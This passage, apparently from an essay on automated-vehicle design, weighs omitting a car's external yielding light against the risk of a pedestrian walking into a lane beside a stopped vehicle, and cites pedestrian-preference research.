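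The remaining option is to omit the signal, either always, which de Winter and Dodou consider conceivable, or whenever the car can't tell who will act on it. Without a light, people wait, as they do now, until they can see that the car is stopping. They may not like this. In research that Tran and colleagues cite, participants wanted cars to signal their intent all the time, not only when giving way. A light that sometimes stays off while the car yields would also be harder to learn. But when a human driver is approaching in a second lane going the same way, the pedestrian would spend those few extra seconds waiting instead of walking out from behind the van into that lane.
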